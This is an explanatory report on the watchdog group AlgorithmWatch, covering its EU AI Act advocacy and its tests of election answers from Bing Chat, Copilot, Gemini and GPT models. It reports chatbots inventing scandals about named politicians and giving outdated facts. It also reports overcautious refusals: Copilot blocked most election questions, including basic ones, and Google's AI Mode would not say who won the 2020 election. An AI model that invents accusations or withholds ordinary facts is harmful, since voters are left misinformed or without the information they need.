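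Border surveillance became a regular subject, under the title "Automation on the Move". Reporters studied EU-funded projects, including mobile surveillance systems for the EU's external and internal borders. The European Commission told them that it does not monitor whether the results of such projects reach the market after funding ends. It also admitted that it has no rigorous definitions or methods for checking claims that automated border surveillance can be environmentally sustainable. Another investigation covered "biometrics on the move", technology meant to identify travelers without making them stop.

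These stories document poor oversight of public spending. They provide less evidence of what happens to people at borders, because many of the systems are research projects that may never go into use. AlgorithmWatch's warnings about mass surveillance are therefore mostly about what the technology could do.

AlgorithmWatch's most direct evidence of corporate influence concerned data centers. In 2026 it and Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, found that the Commission had copied an amendment from Microsoft and the lobby group Digital Europe into its data center policy. The amendment keeps the energy and water use of individual centers secret. Matching text is much better evidence of influence than a lobbyist's claim of success, and AlgorithmWatch rarely has such clear evidence that its own campaigns had an effect.

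### The Swiss organization

AlgorithmWatch planned its Swiss branch at the end of 2019 with support from the Migros Pioneer Fund, which belongs to the Swiss retail group Migros. In January 2020 it advertised for someone to set up the office, find staff and raise money (*Job offer*, 2020). Anna Mätzener, a mathematician who had worked as an editor and a schoolteacher, opened the Zurich office in September 2020. According to AlgorithmWatch Switzerland's *Let's celebrate*, Angela Müller joined in March 2021 to work on policy, and Tobias Urech joined that June to run campaigns and fundraising.

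Mätzener left in October 2022, and Müller became director the following month. Three new colleagues joined that autumn, bringing the team to five. At the end of the year the organization secured a multi-year grant from Stiftung Mercator Schweiz to come after its Migros funding, according to AlgorithmWatch CH's *Jahresbericht 2022*. Spielkamp signed that report as president, so he had a formal role in Zurich before Müller acquired her quarter share in the Berlin company.

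Müller was still executive director in 2026. Her deputy, Stephanie Gygax, had previously managed the portfolio on algorithmic systems at the Mercator Foundation Switzerland, the organization's main new funder. AlgorithmWatch discloses Gygax's earlier job in *Stephanie Gygax (she/her)*. Such moves are common in a small country's non-profit sector, but they make it harder for outsiders to judge how independent a group is from its funder.

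The first large campaign was against face recognition in public spaces. AlgorithmWatch CH ran it with Amnesty International Switzerland and Digitale Gesellschaft, a Swiss digital rights group. More than 10,000 people signed the petition, which the groups delivered to Switzerland's largest cities in May 2022. Local politicians filed motions in several cities. By the end of the year Zurich and St. Gallen had decided on bans, and AlgorithmWatch CH described both decisions as a direct effect of its work.

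The timing fits that claim, but the councils' decisions also depended on local politicians and the two partner organizations. City bans have limited reach because a city can set rules for its own authorities but not for the federal police.

The campaign for a register of algorithms is easier to trace. On 17 January 2022, members of five parties, from the Social Democrats to the right-wing Swiss People's Party, asked the government of the canton of Zurich to list the automated decision-making systems its administration used. *Transparenz über den Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung*, their motion (Yuste, Mäder and colleagues, 2022), called for the register to explain each system's purpose, legal basis, data and logic. It cited recommendations by a University of Zurich initiative, which appear to come from a 2021 position paper that Mätzener and Spielkamp had written with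 14 other people. A later motion for a register in Basel-Stadt, from a committee of the cantonal parliament, the Grosser Rat, names both of them as co-authors of the paper.

AlgorithmWatch CH announced in its report for 2022 that Zurich would be the first canton to keep such a register. The cantonal parliament took more than three further years to pass the law, which it did on 23 March 2026 by 153 votes to 24. The cantonal government had confirmed that the clause on the register came from the 2022 motion (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, 2025). The law goes further than the motion because it also applies to municipalities, but the government planned to list only systems that may affect fundamental rights. In April 2026 the government opened a consultation on who should keep the register and what it should contain (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, *Verordnung über die Information und den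 Datenschutz*, 2026). The law is the Swiss organization's best-documented success, although the register did not yet exist when the consultation opened.

It has had less success with national rules. AlgorithmWatch CH (2024) called for legislation while the Swiss government was examining whether the country needed AI rules. In February 2025 the government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and adapt existing laws, rather than adopt a law like the EU's AI Act. AlgorithmWatch CH had criticized that convention in March 2024 as too lenient toward technology companies and security authorities.

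From November 2022 to October 2025, AlgorithmWatch CH took part in FINDHR, an EU-funded research project that developed methods and training to prevent software from discriminating against job applicants. In 2026 the Swiss branch worked on AI and democracy, including AI summaries in search engines. In September of that year it published an investigation into the water consumption of Swiss data centers.

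### Four demands on the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The law bans a few uses of AI, sets duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and leaves most other systems largely unregulated. AlgorithmWatch supported the idea of a law but did not want Germany to wait for it. In *Innovation ermöglichen und Vertrauen schaffen durch gute Regulierung*, a 2022 paper for the Social Democrats, AlgorithmWatch warned that automated systems were already affecting people.

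AlgorithmWatch's best-known demand was a ban on remote biometric identification in public, because a camera network that can recognize everyone makes it impossible to attend a protest anonymously. Together with other groups, it asked the German government in an open letter to support a strong ban. Many governments wanted exceptions for the police, arguing that face recognition could help find missing children or stop terrorist attacks. The final law bans the police from using live identification in public except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent attacks and other serious threats, or locate suspects in serious cases. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use. The police may also search recorded footage under weaker conditions. AlgorithmWatch therefore got a ban, but with most of the exceptions governments had wanted. Countries may pass stricter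 rules, so the organization now wants a national ban in Germany.

AlgorithmWatch also wanted organizations to assess a risky system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Commission's proposal placed most duties on developers, who cannot fully know how a welfare office or an employer will use their product. The main objection was that the GDPR already requires a similar assessment for risky uses of personal data. The final law requires the new assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for certain decisions about customers. They can build on their GDPR assessment. An ordinary private company that screens job applicants with AI does not have to do the new assessment, even though hiring counts as high-risk.

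The demand for a public register was more successful. Developers must enter most high-risk systems in an EU database, and public authorities must also register their use of them, which is close to what the 2020 report had recommended. But governments did not want police and border operations disclosed, and the entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. This exception covers the border systems that AlgorithmWatch's journalists have found hard to investigate.

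The Commission's proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. These models became an issue only during the negotiations. AlgorithmWatch argued in an op-ed that generative AI should be neither the "stowaway" nor the "gravedigger" of the law. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and preferred codes of conduct, partly because they feared for Europe's own developers. The final law still required developers to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. Of the four demands, the one on general-purpose AI changed the original proposal most, though ChatGPT's sudden success probably contributed more to that change than any campaign.

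AlgorithmWatch's verdict on the AI Act deal became harsher within weeks. On 9 December 2023, just after negotiators had agreed, it published a statement whose headline referred to "key safeguards and dangerous loopholes", according to AlgorithmWatch CH's list of media releases. In a headline on 25 January 2024, it accused Europe of embracing "Big Tech and Security Hardliners". The law came into force in August 2024.

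### The dispute over delaying the law

The AI Act was due to apply in stages. Its bans took effect in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, while most duties for high-risk systems were to follow in August 2026. On 3 July 2025 nearly 50 heads of large European companies asked for a two-year pause. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reported that AlgorithmWatch and other digital rights groups replied in September with an open letter, warning that further delay would weaken people's protection and the EU's credibility.

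The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, as part of a package of changes called the AI Omnibus. It said that member states had been slow to implement the law and that companies needed more time to adapt. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but wanted bigger changes, as Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported. One was a higher computing threshold for the models that face the strictest rules. The AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026.

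Many duties for high-risk AI systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. In *The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch and eight other groups argued that the changes "should not have happened". Companies can use risky systems for longer without the safeguards, and other lobbyists may learn that they can reopen a law before it applies.

The delay could also let some sensitive systems escape the rules permanently, as Soares (2026) pointed out in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. The AI Act does not generally cover high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their developers change them significantly. However, the original law set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

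AlgorithmWatch's case against any delay is less convincing on technical standards. Companies need these standards to know how to meet many of the law's duties, and AlgorithmWatch itself criticized the Commission for not having them ready in time. Enforcing the original deadline would have left companies with a lot of uncertainty, which supports a short delay but does not explain why the EU also weakened other parts of the law.

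One of those parts concerns AI in machinery, which now falls mainly under machinery law. AlgorithmWatch objects that such law deals with physical safety, while AI in a factory may also monitor workers or set their pace. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the official answer that the Commission can add AI requirements to the machinery rules. But these would cover only health and safety, so they don't resolve AlgorithmWatch's objection.

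The critics did stop one proposal. A developer may decide that a system is not high-risk even though it is used in a high-risk area such as hiring. The Commission wanted to exempt these developers from registering such systems, which would have made their decisions almost invisible. The final law keeps the duty to register but requires less information.

The groups also complained that lawmakers had added new bans to what was supposed to be a technical file, including a ban on AI-generated sexual images of people made without their consent. AlgorithmWatch's position was less consistent, because it had used the same procedure to submit recommendations for a deepfake ban.

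The public database that AlgorithmWatch had fought to protect is also late and will not be ready until mid-to-late 2027, according to *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026), published by the news site Euractiv.

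## Chatbot tests, data requests and work on generative AI, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 companies began building chatbots into their search engines, and AlgorithmWatch started testing these chatbots. Such tests do not need volunteers, because researchers can ask the questions themselves. But only the companies know what real users ask and what they do with the answers, so AlgorithmWatch also requested company data under the DSA.

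### Bing Chat and the elections of October 2023

Microsoft added Bing Chat, which it later renamed Copilot, to its search engine in February 2023. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write answers from web search results. AlgorithmWatch tested it with AI Forensics, another European non-profit that investigates algorithms, and the Swiss public broadcasters SRF and RTS. The tests covered the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse on 8 October 2023 and the Swiss federal election on 22 October.

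AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023) describes the method. Academics and data journalists helped draft questions that voters might ask about candidates, polls, voting and party positions. From late August to early October, automated browsers with Swiss or German internet addresses put the questions to Bing Chat. The team had written 3,515 prompts but could use only 867 because of Microsoft's defenses against automated access. It collected 5,759 answers, and thirteen people then classified 1,374 of them as accurate, evasive or factually wrong.

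The researchers judged 420 answers wrong (31%), 538 evasive (39%) and 416 accurate (30%). Many wrong answers were out of date. Bing Chat often named Volker Bouffier as the conservatives' lead candidate in Hesse, although he had retired from politics more than a year earlier. On 12 September it put the Freie Wähler, a Bavarian party, at 4% in the polls, when forecasts ranged from 12% to 17%, according to AlgorithmWatch. Its answers also included invented scandals, such as a story that a Swiss member of parliament had taken money from a lobby group. Wrong answers often cited reliable websites that had the correct information.

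The 31% measures errors on the test questions, not on the questions voters asked. Nobody outside Microsoft knew what voters were asking, and some of the test questions were leading, such as a request to explain why a named politician faced corruption allegations. The test gives stronger evidence that the chatbot was inconsistent. The team asked it 13 times in German who was running in Hesse, and it answered correctly only about a fifth of the time, although the correct information was online throughout.

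Before publishing its first results in October, AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft six of the prompts. Microsoft replied that it had already made significant improvements and corrected some of the answers. After the elections, the team tried these prompts again, along with 14 that Microsoft had not seen. Poll figures had improved, and the chatbot no longer recommended extremist Telegram channels. But when the team asked it three times about corruption allegations, it twice gave an invented story. AlgorithmWatch concluded that Microsoft was "unable or unwilling" to fix the problem. These few manual tests, done after about a month, show that the repair was incomplete, but they can't show how much the overall error rate changed.

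According to AlgorithmWatch's annual report for 2024, the European Commission cited this research in its guidelines for large platforms on reducing risks to elections.

### The 2024 state elections

For its next, much larger study, AlgorithmWatch tested Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and two OpenAI models before the elections in Thuringia and Saxony on 1 September 2024 and in Brandenburg on 22 September. CASM Technology helped to collect the data. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports 817 prompts on 14 topics, from voting dates to candidates' positions, which produced 598,717 responses between 29 July and 30 September.

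AlgorithmWatch published interim results in August, based on 512 prompts and 107,021 answers. Marsh (2024), in *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods*, listed the labels used to judge the answers: refusal, inaccurate, caution, incomplete, biased and harmful. An answer could have more than one label. For example, a correct answer that advised the user to check other sources counted as accurate "with caution". An invented scandal about a candidate counted as harmful.

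| Model | How the team reached it | Inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | the public chatbot | about 5–10% of the questions it answered |
| Google Gemini | programming interface | 45% before 1 September, 60% before 22 September |
| GPT-3.5 | programming interface | about 30% |
| GPT-4o | programming interface | about 14% |

These figures can't be used to rank the products, because the team could not test them all in the same way. It could automate questions to the public chatbot only for Copilot. For the others it had to use the interface through which software developers connect to a model, which may lack the chatbot's safeguards. Google objected in August that users would normally reach Gemini through its app or website, where it blocked election questions. AlgorithmWatch agreed that the blocking there was extremely effective, so the high error rate mattered mainly for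 other products built on Gemini. OpenAI did not reply.

Several models did badly on the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, a party founded that year, and on little-known candidates. They invented names for the party or merged people with the same name. All of them reliably rejected calls for violence against politicians.

The error rates from 2023 and 2024 are out of date because companies have since replaced these models. AlgorithmWatch's own figures showed that GPT-4o made about half as many errors as GPT-3.5. The Reuters Institute's *Grok’s responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate* covered the 2025 federal election. In 2026 DIW Berlin, an economic research institute, asked five chatbots what different governments would mean for Germany and for the state of Saxony-Anhalt, and judged most of the answers well-founded and balanced. Spielkamp wrote in the 2024 annual report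 that language models cannot overcome their tendency to produce false statements. He may be right that some errors will always remain, but that is little guide to how often they occur.

AlgorithmWatch does not seem to have repeated the chatbot test. In May 2026, the 2024 study was still the newest item on chatbots in *#election*, a list of its work on elections. AlgorithmWatch's next election test, in September 2026, examined Google's search engine.

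### Why Copilot began blocking election questions

On 28 August 2024, four days before the first two elections, Microsoft changed how Copilot handled questions about them. AlgorithmWatch describes the change as one of its main successes, but has given differing accounts of what happened.

In the annual report, Spielkamp wrote that Copilot had answered "nearly all" questions about candidates before that day and blocked more than 80% of them afterwards. The study found a smaller change, with Copilot already blocking about 35% of all questions in August and about 80% later. It still blocked questions about parties and candidates less reliably, and for some of these topics it blocked only 2%.

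The accounts also give different causes. Spielkamp wrote, "We forced their hand", and added that Microsoft had probably consulted its senior management. The Tech Research section of the same report instead cites more effective data sharing with Microsoft, and the study describes Microsoft as the only company that worked with AlgorithmWatch.

The timing suggests that AlgorithmWatch had some influence, since it had told the companies about its findings that month and the change followed before the vote. But Microsoft also had its own reason to tighten the safeguards just before an election, and it had introduced blocking before this study. AI Forensics' *Chatbots* found that Copilot blocked 90% of English prompts about the EU election but only 28% of German ones, an obvious gap in the German safeguard. Microsoft replied to the interim results that Copilot relied on highly ranked search results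 and that it was monitoring the elections to improve its systems, which does not settle whether AlgorithmWatch influenced the change.

Google and OpenAI also received findings, but AlgorithmWatch saw no change in their models, which suggests that Microsoft's willingness to cooperate mattered at least as much as outside pressure. AlgorithmWatch probably helped to extend an existing safeguard, or made Microsoft extend it sooner. The case for AlgorithmWatch's influence would be stronger with evidence that blocking in Dutch or Swedish, which was also weak, had not improved at the same time.

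It is less clear that the change helped voters. Copilot most often blocked questions about the election process, such as how to vote, and official websites answer those questions well. When it did answer, 5–10% of its answers contained clear errors and 93% included links, mostly to reliable sources. Blocking therefore prevented many more correct answers than wrong ones, unless the blocked questions were much harder. Blocking was also weakest for questions about candidates, where an invented scandal could do the most damage.

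AlgorithmWatch's argument is that a company should not offer answers on elections if it cannot guarantee their accuracy. It recommends guiding users to reliable information written by people. A refusal with a link to the election authority would do little harm, but a bare refusal can leave someone without basic facts. In 2023 AlgorithmWatch itself had complained that evasive answers to simple questions about candidates made Bing Chat less useful. A recent American case shows how far refusals can go. In October 2026 Google's AI Mode, a chatbot within its search engine, would not tell users in the United States who had won the 2020 presidential election. Google called this a technical gap, according to Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*

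### The Tech Research team and the first data requests

AlgorithmWatch set up its Tech Research team under Oliver Marsh in summer 2024, partway through this work. The team does its own studies and draws on outside experts. In shorter projects, it found severe problems in a dashboard that Meta provided for the European Parliament election and reported them to the Commission, and it worked with other civil society groups and large platforms on hypothetical cases of systemic risk under the DSA.

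The team's work on data access began with a request that AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics announced on 15 February 2024, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Press*. AlgorithmWatch asked Microsoft and Google for data on how people used their chatbots before the European Parliament election. It filed the request on 17 February, the day the DSA's rules on internal data should have started to work, but researchers had to wait another 20 months for the EU to finish the detailed procedure.

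Microsoft nevertheless provided some basic usage data for the state elections, probably without an order from a regulator. The data showed that in the four days around each vote, Copilot received a few thousand queries that were likely about the elections. It did not show whether people were deciding how to vote or looking up the results. Even so, this is some of the most useful evidence in the study, because it suggests that few voters in these states were relying on Copilot. AlgorithmWatch had essentially one chance to request data and could not refine its request after seeing what Microsoft first sent. Google does not appear to have supplied any usage data.

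In early October 2025 AlgorithmWatch, the Mozilla Foundation and a research group called the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory asked six large platforms for regular lists of the most-viewed content in each EU country, to be shared with more than 20 research organizations. The request covered only public data. The partners do not seem to have announced how the platforms responded.

### Google's AI Overviews

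AI Overviews are answers that Google generates and places above the ordinary search results. Unlike a chatbot's answers, they appear to people who only wanted to search. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), Google introduced them in a few EU countries in early 2025 and offered them in every EU country except France by October.

AlgorithmWatch objected to Google's AI Overviews on accuracy and economic grounds. Google said it would not show them for news or political topics, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* In September 2025, however, the team easily got them for searches about the German government, and several named Olaf Scholz as chancellor after he had left office. The economic objection was that websites lose visitors and advertising revenue if people read a summary of their information without clicking on a link.

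That September AlgorithmWatch joined other non-profits and media organizations in a complaint to the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator for the DSA. They called AI Overviews a "Traffic Killer". Soon afterwards the team found it harder to get overviews on politics, but acknowledged that Google might have made this change because of the complaint or for another reason. The regulator does not appear to have announced a decision by late 2026.

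On 30 October 2025 AlgorithmWatch announced one of the first requests under the new procedure for obtaining internal data. It wanted to know how many people still visited websites after a search and how many stayed on Google to read the overview. The request went to the Bundesnetzagentur, which can also mediate if Google refuses. Google said it had assessed the risks of the service, but AlgorithmWatch criticized the lack of detail. AlgorithmWatch has not reported receiving the data.

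The data would be valuable, but total clicks would not be enough to measure the effect of overviews. Google may show overviews mostly for simple questions, where fewer people would click on a link anyway. Researchers would need to compare similar searches with and without an overview.

AlgorithmWatch returned to elections before the September 2026 votes in Saxony-Anhalt, Berlin and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, examining when Google showed AI Overviews for searches about them. It compared the results to roulette. Reuter (2026) reported in *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen*, for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, that the main finding was that Google's choices were opaque and hard to follow. Renascence, a news digest, put the sample at 4,480 searches. Overviews appeared for some queries but not for similar ones, and they drew on a narrow range of sources in which YouTube was prominent.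 The findings do not include a newer error rate to compare with those from 2023 and 2024.

### The Swiss research on AI summaries

AlgorithmWatch CH studied the same technology before Switzerland voted on the "10 million initiative" on 14 June 2026. The proposal, from the right-wing Swiss People's Party, would have required the government to keep the population below 10 million. Voters rejected it by 55% to 45%.

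Hertweck's *Restricted (Over)view* explains how her team and the University of Zurich collected the data. From 13 April, software sent 456 different queries in five languages to Google and Bing, twice a day from Zurich and Bern. It ran 192,976 searches and saved 47,728 AI summaries with about 940,000 references. More than half of the references were to 78 web addresses. Seven people read 638 of the most-cited links and recorded, among other things, whether each one supported or opposed the initiative.

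Google answered 43% of the queries in the main analysis with an AI summary, according to Swissinfo's *How Google's AI-generated overviews shape Swiss democracy*. About a third of the cited sources were balanced, and more of the others opposed the initiative than supported it. AlgorithmWatch CH stressed that this did not show which side the summaries themselves favored, since a summary can cite a critical article and still present both sides. An advertising agency that looked at the answers concluded that Google's summaries leaned towards the initiative's supporters.

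The counts of sources also need a baseline, because more websites may have opposed the initiative than supported it, and then even a neutral selection would contain more critical sources. The team saved the full results pages, so it could compare the summaries' sources with the ordinary links below them.

The comparison between the two search engines is weaker. Bing returned summaries for about 80% of queries in the first days, but the share soon fell almost to zero, and some searches returned unrelated pages in other languages. Hertweck suspected that Microsoft had detected the software. Most of the Bing data therefore comes from the test week of 13 to 20 April, when the team was still changing its queries. Hertweck attributed the differences between the engines to their providers' choices, but these problems may explain some of them. Her argument that researchers need direct access to the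 data is stronger. She also wants Switzerland's planned law on platforms and search engines to cover AI summaries explicitly.

The study is part of a research project on AI and democracy that runs until 2028. The project's other topics for 2026 are AI companions and the use of chatbots by people in government, according to AlgorithmWatch CH's *Researching AI, Society & Democracy in Switzerland*.

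*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) gave interim results on chatbots in government. AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for the chatbot prompts of Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. The ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his official role, but he had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spent one or two hours a day using them to structure his thoughts. Marsh's team also gave language models prompts like those officials might write and changed details such as which politician a briefing was for. In some cases this reversed the model's assessment of the evidence, even when the prompt asked for an evidence-based answer. The tests were small and do not show how often this happens in practice.

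### Apps that create nude images

The Tech Research team planned to work on "nudification" apps in 2025. These apps turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake nude pictures. The pictures directly harm the people shown, so researchers do not have to estimate an effect on public opinion.

In October 2025 AlgorithmWatch complained that it had been waiting months for the EU to punish X, formerly Twitter, for what the organization saw as clear violations of the DSA. The Commission fined X €120 million that December, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A few weeks later Grok, the chatbot built into X, caused an international outcry by producing sexualized images of real people.

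In April 2026 AlgorithmWatch submitted recommendations on banning such deepfakes, and the changes to the AI Act that took effect in July included a ban. The outcry over Grok probably contributed more to the ban than the recommendations did, which came five months after the Commission had opened the law for revision. A ban also has to be enforced against the providers of the apps, who can operate outside the EU or reappear under new names.

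### Its own use of AI and its view of existential risk

AlgorithmWatch uses generative AI itself, under a guideline from January 2026. A note in its annual report for 2024, published in 2026, says that staff drafted the policy section with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from material already on the organization's website. The note explains why they considered this proportionate and why there was no security risk. It also says that the head of policy, the executive director and the report's editor reviewed the section.

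The Swiss researchers disclosed more extensive use. They used Claude to help write their data collection software and analyse the data, and they checked the results with separate calculations. Claude also translated the search terms into Romansh, but no native speaker checked the translations. This practice is compatible with AlgorithmWatch's criticism of chatbots, because its staff know the material and can correct mistakes, while a voter asking about an unfamiliar candidate often cannot. The Romansh translations are an exception, though the team disclosed this and asked for corrections.

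AlgorithmWatch also argues that talk of AI as a threat to human survival distracts from the harm that existing systems do, and that exaggerated claims about future AI help companies avoid responsibility for products that already fail. In 2019, Spielkamp dismissed superintelligence as practically irrelevant. In the 2024 annual report, he called it "nonsense" that AI systems are incredibly smart and will solve problems such as hunger and the climate crisis. The Swiss organization opposed a focus on artificial general intelligence in a paper of September 2025.

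The best reply is that a system can be unreliable and still be dangerous, especially once it acts on its own instead of only answering questions. If people could permanently lose control of such systems, governments cannot wait for the harm to occur before they respond. The two concerns do not have to compete, since outside testing, access to company data and duties to report incidents help with both. In his account of Microsoft, Spielkamp wrote that companies often know what is going wrong and act only under outside pressure, which is also a reason to worry about how they would handle much more capable systems. A small organization can reasonably specialize in present harms, but that choice does not show that the larger risk is unreal.
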